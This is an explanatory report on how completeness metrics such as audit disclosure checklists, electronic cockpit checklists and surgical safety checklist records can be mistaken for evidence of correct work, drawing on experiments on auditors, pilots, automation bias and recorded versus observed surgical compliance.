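# Completeness Metrics Mistaken for Evidence of Correctness in Human Oversight

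## Auditors and disclosure checklists

An external auditor examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they show a true and fair view of its finances. In Europe, listed companies prepare those accounts under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). These standards govern measurement, such as how much a damaged asset is now worth or how much of a six-year contract counts as this year's revenue. They also govern disclosure, meaning the facts a company must print about each measurement.

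For each item on a disclosure checklist, the auditor ticks "yes", "no" or "n/a" depending on whether it appears in the accounts. The finished list is a completeness metric, meaning a figure or mark that shows how much of a set of items is done, filled in or cited. Here it measures how many of the disclosures required by the standards are present. It doesn't measure whether the method behind the disclosed figures is acceptable. For example, when a company records an impairment (a write-down of an asset that has lost value), the accounting standard IAS 36 requires it to disclose whether it valued the asset at what a sale would bring or at what continued use would earn. The auditor ticks "yes" once the accounts name one of the two, whether the company had good reason for its choice or picked the figure that suited its managers.

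When the European Commission consulted on audit policy in 2010, business respondents complained that auditors were relying on checklists to satisfy inspectors and that audits were being reduced to reviews of IFRS compliance. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) starts from that complaint and tests the narrower question of whether auditors who have just completed a disclosure checklist judge a doubtful accounting method more favorably.

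### The experiment

The participants were 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of one Big Four accounting firm. Most were staff or senior staff, with five years' experience on average. Each read two short cases about an invented company, with extracts from its draft accounts, and rated the accounting in each case from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable).

In one case, the company makes this year's profit look worse than necessary. It owns a patent recorded at €12 million for a product whose demand has collapsed. Selling the patent would bring in €11 million, while continuing to use it would earn €9 million. Management has already missed its bonus target for the year, and it uses the lower figure to book a loss of €3 million, which reduces the costs it will record in later years. In the other case, the company makes profit look better. It is building an airport-style terminal and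 is close to breaching the terms of a bank loan. In the third year, it decides that it can now estimate the contract's outcome reliably, which lets it book €33.75 million of revenue against €22.5 million of cost. It does so even though costs in the first two years exceeded the plan and a court has provisionally awarded €5 million to neighbouring farmers.

Half the auditors had to complete a disclosure checklist before rating each case, and the other half rated the cases without one. Van Rinsum and colleagues took the checklist items from a list in professional use, 14 for the patent and 11 for the construction contract. They also varied the client. Dutch companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board, so the instructions could tell some auditors that management had hired them and others that an independent audit committee had. Crossing the two variables gave four groups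 of 13 to 15 people.

The accounts contained every relevant item on both lists. The IAS 36 item on the patent list even covered the contested choice, which was which of the two values the company had used. The accounts named one, so the correct answer was "yes".

The table gives the mean ratings that van Rinsum and colleagues report for each group. Averaged over both kinds of client, acceptability in the patent case was 6.22 with the checklist and 4.25 without. (The working paper's text gives the second figure as 4.21, but the group means give 4.25.) In the construction case, it was 5.78 with the checklist and 4.21 without. Differences this large would seldom arise by chance in a sample like this one (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

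| Who hired the auditor | Checklist | Auditors | Patent case | Construction case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management board | No | 13 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Management board | Yes | 14 | 6.93 | 6.57 |
| Audit committee | No | 15 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Audit committee | Yes | 13 | 5.46 | 4.92 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the auditors working for management. Among them, the checklist is associated with a rise of about three points in each case, enough to move the average from the unacceptable half of the scale to the acceptable half. Among those working for the audit committee, the rises are 0.8 and 0.3 points, each smaller than the standard error calculated from the printed figures, so there is little evidence that the checklist affected them.

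*Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2018), published in the *European Accounting Review*, makes a narrower claim than the working paper on the same experiment. The working paper reported that checklists made auditors more lenient in general, and more lenient still when management was the client. It attributed the general effect to automation bias (using an aid in place of one's own search for evidence). The 2018 abstract contains a single prediction, that auditors who feel accountable to management show more pro-client bias after using a checklist. It attributes this to a "less critical state of mind" and does not mention automation bias. The narrower reading fits the experiment's group means better.

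### Filling in the list and scoring it

According to a footnote in the working paper, the auditors did not all fill in the checklists the same way. On average they marked 2.15 of the 14 patent items and 2.78 of the 11 construction items as not disclosed, with wide variation between auditors. Some of these marks were correct, because one patent item and three construction items did not apply to the company, but others were mistakes. The number of items an auditor marked as missing had no significant correlation with the ratings. If auditors had been treating the checklist as evidence, those who found more items missing should have rated the accounting more harshly.

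So filling in the list seems to have mattered more than what the list showed at the end. If so, a mediocre score would reassure people about as well as a perfect one, which is a concern for anyone designing a display around a completeness metric.

This is only a possibility, though. The correlation rests on the 27 auditors who had a checklist, and with so few people a correlation weaker than about 0.38 would not have reached significance. Van Rinsum and colleagues also did not vary the score experimentally. Scores differed because some auditors read more carefully or strictly than others, and strict readers may differ from lax ones in other ways. No auditor in the experiment saw accounts with real gaps. A cleaner test would give some auditors accounts that fail a third of the checklist and see whether they are still lenient.

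The lack of correlation counts against one innocent explanation for the rise in ratings, which is that companies that disclose everything might also be more careful. If they were, a full list would turn up more often when the accounting is sound, and a modest rise in the ratings would be sensible. The rise should then shrink as more items are missing and be about the same whoever hired the auditor, but neither is true in these data.

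### Is the leniency a mistake?

Van Rinsum and colleagues designed both cases to be ambiguous and told participants that there was no single correct answer. By their account, neither method explicitly broke a standard. Because participants were randomly assigned, the checklist, together with the extra minutes it took, probably changed the ratings, even though the ticks carried no information about whether the methods were acceptable. Without a correct answer for comparison, the study can't show whether the checklist users were too lenient or the others too strict. It does show that similar auditors with the same accounts reached different verdicts depending on a form that had no bearing on the question.

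The patent case may have a clearer answer than it seems to. Under IAS 36, a company should use the higher of the two figures. Here that is €11 million, which would make the loss €1 million instead of €3 million. Management argues that its supply contracts rule out a sale. An auditor could find that persuasive, but a strict reader of the standard probably would not. On the strict reading, the higher ratings in the patent case come close to overreliance, which means accepting wrong work because of what a system or display reports. The construction case depends on how far to trust management's estimates, and reasonable auditors could disagree about that.

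The small sample is another reason for caution. Groups of 13 to 15 give noisy averages, and large effects from small groups tend to shrink in replications. Having two cases helps less than it might, because the same 55 people rated both. Van Rinsum, writing for the Rotterdam School of Management (2017), concedes that auditors in other firms or regions might judge differently. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment elsewhere.

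### Why a tick might soften a judgement

Part of the proposed explanation is effort. To judge an ambiguous method, an auditor has to build an argument from scattered facts, whereas ticking boxes is easy and can feel like progress towards an opinion. A questionnaire after the task gives this idea mixed support. The committee's auditors reported a less structured approach when they had used a checklist (4.62 on a seven-point scale, against 5.73 without), as one would expect if the list had displaced their own method. But these were the auditors whose ratings in the task itself barely changed. All four groups found the accounting about equally aggressive, and they did not differ significantly in how critically they said they had looked at the accounts, so if the checklist did make some auditors less critical, they did not notice.

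Dilution is another possible explanation. People make less extreme judgements when they receive irrelevant facts along with relevant ones than when they receive the relevant facts alone, an effect the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named in 1981. Hackenbrack showed in 1992 that auditors do this when they estimate the risk of fraud. Later studies found that making auditors accountable for their judgement did not remove the effect, that time pressure reduced it, and that managers and partners, unlike less senior auditors, did not show it. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a dozen ticked items that are on topic but irrelevant to the judgement could dilute the warning signs in the same way.

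Dilution explains the group means poorly. It pulls a judgement towards the middle of the scale, but the mean for auditors working for management moved past the middle, from 3.77 to 6.93. There is also no obvious reason why irrelevant ticks should dilute judgements more when management is paying.

The remaining explanation is justification. People who must answer to someone tend towards the conclusion that person would like, as Tetlock argued in 1985, and more so when they can still think of themselves as objective. A completed checklist gives an auditor a respectable justification for that conclusion. If this explanation is right, auditors should be lenient when they have a client to please and much less so otherwise, which is roughly the pattern in the table. But it doesn't explain why, without a checklist, the auditors working for management gave the lowest ratings of all. If they wanted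 to please management but lacked a justification, their ratings should have been level with the others or slightly higher. If those 13 people happened to be strict, the three-point jump is an overestimate. Comparing only the auditors who had a checklist avoids that problem, and those working for management still rated the accounting about a point and a half higher than those working for the committee.

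### Fraud checklists

Research on fraud checklists offers a case where the right answer is known, unlike in the disclosure experiment. An auditor using a fraud checklist marks each of a set of "red flags", such as heavy debt or a board that one family controls, as present or absent. These items bear directly on the judgement the auditor is about to make, so harm from a fraud checklist is more surprising than harm from a disclosure checklist, but it is also less direct evidence about completeness metrics.

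In an early experiment in 1989, Pincus gave auditors either a case with fraud or one without, and had some of them complete a red-flag questionnaire. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference in the case without fraud, but in the fraud case, auditors who used it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who did not. Pincus guessed that unaided auditors focused on the bad signs, while the questionnaire led its users to consider a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad ones.

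Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on an actual fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued. The auditors worked with or without a standard risk checklist, and with or without a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of tests to perform). Those with the checklist rated the risk lower, which was a worse assessment because the fraud was real. Those with the standard programme planned a less effective set of tests, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to call in fraud specialists. The second result is arguably more relevant to completeness, because a standard programme defines what counts as having done the work, and auditors who start from one may not plan tests beyond it.

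In the same study, higher risk ratings were associated only with a greater wish to consult specialists, not with better-planned tests. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore do more harm by making auditors less likely to consult specialists than by worsening their test plans.

In an experiment with 140 audit seniors from Big Four firms, Wood tested whether dilution explains these results. All assessed the fraud risk at a fictitious textbook publisher on a scale from 0 to 9, and some filled in a list of 19 red flags. For half the auditors, the case also included six facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the company dropping one of its eleven holidays and its property tax going down. A high-risk version of the case had family members on the board and aggressive sales bonuses for managers; a low-risk version had neither.

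Wood measured dilution as the drop in the average risk rating when the irrelevant facts were added to the case. The rating fell by 0.63 points with the red-flag list and rose by 0.15 without it. Yet when Wood asked the auditors directly about those six facts, they rated nearly all of them as having no effect on fraud risk. Wood's explanation is that a red-flag list describes the typical fraudulent firm, and auditors who have just studied it compare the case with that description. They then treat an irrelevant fact that doesn't match, such as a change in the holidays, as slight evidence against fraud.

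The evidence for this is thin. The difference between aided and unaided auditors is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.040), and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The unaided auditors showed no dilution, contrary to the earlier studies. Pincus's result was also not replicated, which weakens the case against checklists. In the high-risk version with relevant facts only, auditors with the list rated the risk at 7.00 and those without it at 6.07, so the list made them more alert. When irrelevant facts were added, the two groups were about level, at 6.50 and 6.60. In these results, the checklist helped auditors when the file contained only relevant facts, but lost its advantage when the file also contained irrelevant ones, as real audit files do.

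The studies above gave mixed results. Two found lower risk ratings with a checklist in cases of fraud, and one found higher ratings under some conditions. A 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke found that a checklist left auditors no better at assessing the probability of management fraud, though a more advanced expert system did help them tell fraud from honest accounts. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) observe in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that readers often take the fraud experiments as evidence that checklists are dysfunctional, but together the studies support a weaker conclusion.

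### Aids that helped

Other audit aids have improved judgement. Bonner, Libby and Nelson found in 1996 that auditors gave better probability estimates when they had a checklist designed to help them recall what they already knew. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, had 73 auditors evaluate a company's internal controls, the procedures that stop errors and theft. Those who completed a questionnaire correctly identified more design weaknesses than those who wrote a narrative description, though the size of the benefit depended on experience. The questionnaire covers the same controls that the auditors must judge, whereas the disclosure checklist doesn't address whether a method is acceptable. This difference probably explains more of the disagreement between these studies than any general effect of checklists on judgement.

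Who fills in the form also matters. Auditors often receive documentation that the client has already completed, and Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, advise them to finish their own evaluation before reading it. They base this advice on an experiment in which they gave 395 experienced auditors either a blank table of controls or one that the client had filled in, with or without a flowchart of the business process. The auditors with a blank table and a flowchart found the most missing controls. The other three groups did equally badly, including the one that had both the flowchart and the client's completed table, so the completed table seems to have cancelled the flowchart's value. Of all the audit studies, this one has by far the largest sample and is the closest to the ordinary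 position of a reviewer, who has to notice what is missing from a form that somebody else has completed.

Auditors may assess fraud risk better with a narrative than with a checklist. *Fraud Risk Assessment* (Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues, 2022) summarises two experiments from 2018 in which auditors who read a one-page narrative of a real enforcement case assessed risk better than those who used a traditional checklist. One of the Big Four firms changed its fraud training as a result. The Journal of Accountancy had already given practitioners similar advice, citing research in which auditors who used open-ended questions to develop their own risk factors outperformed those who relied on a checklist. *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, an American Accounting Association review of studies from 2017 to 2023, includes the finding that structured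 brainstorming technology, a newer aid than the checklist, can also reduce auditors' performance.

In the article for the Rotterdam School of Management, Van Rinsum recommends prompting auditors to expect mistakes and to consider why management might have reported opportunistically, and giving audit committees more say over who audits the company. An older experiment offers some support for such prompts. Lowe and Reckers found in 2000 that an aid that made auditors think through the harm a favourable opinion might cause led them to insist on writing down obsolete stock, against the client's explicit wish. It is an open question whether a similar prompt would still work on an auditor who has just ticked fourteen boxes, though testing this would be fairly inexpensive.

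## Pilots and electronic checklists

Airline pilots use two kinds of checklist. Crews run a normal checklist at a fixed point in every flight, such as before take-off, mostly to confirm settings they have already made from memory. They use a non-normal checklist to work through a fault, such as a hydraulic failure, and have not memorised most of its steps. With a paper checklist of either kind, the crew have to keep track of their place themselves. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), notes that paper also adds to a pilot's workload, since somebody has to hold the card.

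An electronic checklist appears on a cockpit screen and keeps the crew's place. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the one Boeing built for its 777 airliner. A box marks the current line and jumps to any item still incomplete. If something more urgent interrupts the crew, the list reopens where they left it. The screen always offers the next normal checklist in the sequence, and the words "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appear only when no item remains open.

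For many checklist items, the 777's computers also read the position of a switch or lever, and the line turns green only when the position is right. When a fault message appears, the system queues the matching non-normal checklist for the crew.

This makes the display a better completeness metric than the auditors' disclosure checklist. A green line on a sensed item is evidence that the aircraft is in the state the item calls for, but not that the crew are working through the right checklist. The system matches the checklist to the fault message, and a message can describe a symptom of another fault. For example, when an engine stops, its oil pressure falls, and the resulting alert can lead the crew to the low-oil-pressure checklist.

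### Accidents that tracking might have prevented

Boorman gives two examples of what can go wrong with paper checklists. In the first, from 1996, the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the checklist item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high flow. The flaps and landing gear then failed to extend normally, and the captain landed much too fast with the gear up. Everyone on board got out safely.

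In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 got distracted while taxiing and never ran the Taxi checklist, the only one with an item for the flaps. The first officer then read through the Before Takeoff checklist, but finishing it could not have revealed that the flaps were not set, because it did not include them. The take-off warning system also failed to sound, and the crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. On a 777, the screen would have offered the Taxi checklist first and kept the flaps item open until the flaps had moved.

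To estimate how often such a display would help, Boorman looked at accidents between late 1978 and 2001 involving large Western-built jets with two-pilot cockpits. After an initial review of several hundred, Boorman and a Boeing flight instructor analysed 81 in detail. For each, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that, if so, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two and added up the results, so an accident with a 50% chance of a checklist error and an 80% chance of prevention would count as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

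By this method, the 777's checklist would have prevented 15.2 of the accidents. A simpler version, with no sensing and no link to fault messages, would have prevented 8.3. A hypothetical version that also warned crews about an unfinished take-off or landing checklist would have prevented 19.5.

Boorman acknowledges that both analysts worked for Boeing on this product and that nobody had tested their probability estimates experimentally. The method also counts only benefits, because the analysts reviewed past accidents and asked whether an electronic checklist would have prevented them. They did not look for accidents that a sensing display might cause. In 2001 the 777 had been flying with one for only about five years, so there was little record to search. Nearly half of the estimated benefit comes from the sensing and the link to fault messages, the features that worried NASA researchers.

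### An engine shutdown in the simulator

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two electronic checklists that NASA installed in a flight simulator at its Ames Research Center. The "manual-sensed" version required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it, while the "automatic-sensed" version marked completed items without acknowledgement. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs, using one of these versions or a paper checklist. Degani and Palmer report evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that fully monitors the crew's actions.

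*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined how crews with the three checklists handled an engine problem. Later papers by members of the group described the problem in more detail. Shortly after take-off, the crew received contradictory signs of an engine fire. The automatic-sensed checklist pointed towards shutting down engine 1, but this was the wrong action because the engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and engine 2 had the worse damage.

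The trade publication Aviation Today reports that 25% of the crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the automatic-sensed version. These percentages almost certainly represent one of four crews and three of four. If they describe the twelve crews in Degani and Palmer's account, four crews must have used each of the three checklists, because no other division gives exact quarters.

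The sample is too small to establish the effect. If the checklist made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about half the time (p = 0.49 on Fisher's exact test). If one crew in each group had decided differently, the two groups could have had the same result. NASA would have needed about 15 to 20 crews per group to reliably detect a true difference of 25% versus 75%. The study is better read as a plausible warning than as a measurement, and the 1992 abstract is also worded cautiously.

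The same abstract also compares crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory, and it concludes that both working from memory and using the more automatic checklists can discourage crews from gathering information. If that is right, the harm may not come from a reassuring screen itself, since crews who work from memory have no such screen and can still get through the steps without stopping to look at the engine.

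### Working with an automated monitor

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a much larger experiment on automation bias in general. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into its red zone.

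Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. The researchers told the students that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the monitor did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
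| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the monitor got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row shows omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't announce it. The next row shows commission errors, where a person follows a wrong direction from the aid. People without an aid can't make commission errors, so that row has no baseline. The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but the average it reports implies 59%. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing an event, which makes both groups look more alert than they were. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between 41% and 3%.

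When the monitor made no announcement, students seem to have assumed that nothing needed attention. A reviewer might make a similar assumption when a checklist has no open items, although the monitor was not itself a completeness metric.

Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall. It gained them about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. On these averages, a monitor would have to be wrong on roughly one event in five before it did more harm than good, assuming that people still relied on it just as much and that every error mattered equally. The second assumption fails in a cockpit, where one wrong engine shutdown can do more harm than many missed waypoint calls.

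The aided students' score of 88.67 was also almost the same as the monitor's own score of 88. The students had perfectly accurate gauges and could overrule the monitor whenever the two disagreed. They caught some of its mistakes but made about as many of their own on events it got right. This result is discouraging for anyone relying on a human to oversee an automated system, because the students and monitor together were hardly more accurate than the monitor alone.

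Overconfidence in the monitor doesn't explain the errors very well, since the students thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, and it actually announced 94%. The errors were more closely related to how the students saw their own role. Those who said the monitor let them offload responsibility for the task made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had relied on the monitor may have been describing what they did.

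### A false fire message

Students taking part for course credit may not behave like pilots. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested professional pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. At one point, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire.

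Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

The pilots' questionnaire answers did not support one possible defense of the shutdown, that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing an engine unnecessarily. When describing how they had reached their decisions, some pilots also remembered seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there.

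The false memories matter for oversight more widely. These pilots had a sensible standard of evidence, and at least some seem to have believed they had met it. If a supervisor had asked them afterwards whether they had cross-checked the message, they could have sincerely given a wrong answer. A record of which displays a pilot had looked at would be better evidence.

### What reduced the errors

In the same experiment, Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may be more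 inclined both to feel accountable and to check. The pattern does not show that an airline could produce the same effect by telling pilots they are accountable.

It may also matter whom people feel accountable to. A pilot who feels responsible for getting the diagnosis right has a reason to keep looking, but the auditors answered to management, which may have given them a reason to stop.

Skitka's report also describes a training experiment in which 144 students did a shorter version of the monitoring task. The researchers told some students that they could verify the monitor's directions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. They told a third group to verify the directions and also explained the bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

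Students told that they could verify the directions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they must verify followed 3.31. Students given an explanation of the bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction on the screen made no difference. The explanation seems to have reduced errors more than the order to verify did, though students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions.

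None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a wrong direction gives people something to verify. When the monitor stays silent, even a person who has learned about the bias has to keep scanning the gauges without a cue.

A second person did not help either. Students worked alone in half of the sessions and in pairs in the other half, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. One possible reason is that people often put in less effort when they share a task. Another is that the experimenters gave each "co-pilot" 75 multiplication problems to work on, as a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A co-pilot with no other work might have caught more errors, but that situation is rare on airline flights. In a parallel NASA experiment, two-person crews of professional pilots also made both kinds of error, but there were no solo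 pilots for comparison.

### Fewer skipped steps, weaker diagnosis

Boorman's analysis and the NASA experiments are compatible because they concern different parts of the job. When something goes wrong in flight, the crew have to diagnose the problem and then carry out the right procedure. An electronic checklist is very good at tracking the procedure, but it measures completion against the items on a checklist that somebody or something has already chosen. If that choice rests on a wrong diagnosis, the crew can complete every item and still shut down the healthier engine.

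The display may also make a wrong diagnosis harder to notice. A pilot with a paper list has to look at the controls and instruments to confirm each item, and may see something odd while doing so. Automatic sensing removes much of the need to look. In their 1992 paper, Mosier and colleagues worried about crews learning the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems.

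*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) explains more generally why this is risky. Early pilots judged height and distance by looking outside. In a modern cockpit, pilots often can't compare a reading with the world, so they must check that the displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Mosier argues that many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in such cockpits happen because pilots miss an inconsistency between displays.

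Such an inconsistency can be small. Near Strasbourg, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain several miles short of the airport. Investigators believe the pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, where the setting "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The number looked right for what the pilots intended, and they could have seen the error only by comparing it with the active mode.

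A sensed checklist item makes a narrower comparison, between one control and the position the list requires. That is enough to catch the missed hydraulic setting at Houston. It would not catch a set of readings that each look acceptable but don't make sense together, unless someone had foreseen that combination and written an item for it.

More recent work would automate more of the procedure. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) tested automated checklist handling with 12 commercial pilots in two fault scenarios and compared it with a checklist of the kind used on the Boeing 787. Such a system could plausibly help pilots when they are stressed and short of time. But the study explicitly excluded complacency and automation bias, so it can't show whether pilots would notice when the system was working through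 the wrong checklist.

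## Surgical checklists and recorded compliance

Unlike the 777's electronic checklist, a surgical checklist has no sensors. A member of staff ticks the items, so the completeness metric is reliable only if that person ticks them accurately.

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items that the team go through aloud in three pauses. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, staff confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and risk of heavy bleeding. At "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, agrees on the patient, site and procedure, and hears what the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses are worried about. At "sign out", before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the sponges and instruments are accounted for, and the team discuss recovery. Much of the benefit is supposed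 to come from the talking, because the surgeon may expect heavy bleeding that the anaesthetist doesn't know to expect.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

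The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. Staff carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% after. This completeness metric was a poor guide to which hospitals improved. At one hospital in a rich country, the figure was 94% in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At one in a poorer country, no patient received all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Timely antibiotics probably explain part of the second drop, since their use rose from 30% to 96% of the operations that called for them. The first hospital's improvement must have come from something the six steps don't include, such as the team briefings, or from something other than the checklist.

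### Ontario's 98%

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they introduced the checklist, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The risk of complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

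Hospitals across the province reported 92% compliance with the checklist from April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that. But 37 of the 101 hospitals had only started using a checklist that April, so the 92% includes their first weeks with it. In the earlier study, each of the eight hospitals had a full-time data collector and visits from the investigators, yet they completed all six steps for only 57% of patients.

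These percentages have different denominators. Ontario's is a percentage of operations, and a hospital could count an operation as compliant without reporting how many items the team had discussed. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said that staff marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. A surgeon in British Columbia said that if a team had done some part of it, "then it's considered complete". Most of the clinicians invited did not take part, so the interviews can't show how common this was.

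### Comparing the record with the operation

Researchers have measured the gap between recorded and actual compliance by watching operations. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often left out individual items, and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed comparison, using video of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room. That hospital's checklist has 28 items, which a nurse on the team ticks on a computer. On average, the records showed 89% of the items as done, while the video showed 47%. The records showed sign-outs for 42 operations, but the video showed sign-outs in only 36.

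Part of this gap arose because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud during the right pause. Staff did check the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they confirmed it aloud in only one operation. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. A nurse who ticked those boxes was therefore recording real work. That defence doesn't cover items that consist of talking, such as team introductions, which were recorded as done in 43 of the 45 operations but took place in only three on the video.

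Five of the sign-in items concern the risk of aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs), antibiotics, blood loss, imaging and the anaesthetic machine. The nurse ticked all five in 31 operations and none in the other 14. On the video, teams discussed aspiration in 30 operations, antibiotics in five, blood loss in two, and imaging and the machine in one each. Nurses seem to have ticked or skipped the five boxes as a block rather than recording each item as it happened.

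For each item, Møller and colleagues give the number of operations in which the video showed the team discussing it, the number in which the record showed it ticked, and how often the two agreed. These figures are enough to calculate how often the nurse ticked an item when the team had discussed it and how often when they had not. The last column below divides the first rate by the second. This ratio is the tick's diagnostic value, or how many times as likely a tick is when the team discussed the item as when they did not. A value of 1 means that the tick gives no information.

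| Item | Ticked when spoken | Ticked when not spoken | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known allergies | 34 of 37 (92%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1.23 |
| Patient consent | 31 of 32 (97%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 1.14 |
| Surgeon's concerns | 29 of 31 (94%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 1.09 |
| Risk of aspiration | 21 of 30 (70%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 1.05 |
| Risk of airway problems | 11 of 15 (73%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 1.05 |
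| Anaesthetist's concerns | 9 of 10 (90%) | 31 of 35 (89%) | 1.02 |

The groups are small, so the order of the rows means little, but none of the values is far above 1. The value for confirming the surgical site at sign-in is exactly 1 because the nurse ticked that item in all 45 operations, both the 21 in which the team said it and the 24 in which they did not.

The Danish study covered only one operating room, but studies elsewhere have found similar gaps. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study by Rennie and colleagues of 212 blood-vessel procedures, in which teams also reported doing more of the time-out than the video showed. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen, 2021) found a significant difference between documented and observed use at a hospital in Adelaide. Hospitals in Colorado had described checklists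 as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which drew on 854 direct observations at ten of them, found large differences between hospitals even on basics such as team introductions.

Observers make mistakes too. *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist* (Poon, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2013) compared 48 time-outs watched by medical students with 145 watched by nurses. The two groups recorded significantly different compliance rates for 10 of the 11 items. They watched different operations, so some of the difference may be real, but probably not all of it.

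### What a manager can infer from "100% complete"

Suppose a manager at the Copenhagen hospital knows that teams discuss the risk of aspiration in 30 of 45 operations, or 67%. The manager then checks the record of one operation to see whether the item is ticked. Teams had the discussion in 21 of the 31 operations with a tick, so a tick should raise the estimated chance that this team had it to 68%. An empty box should lower it to 64%, so the manager learns almost nothing in either case.

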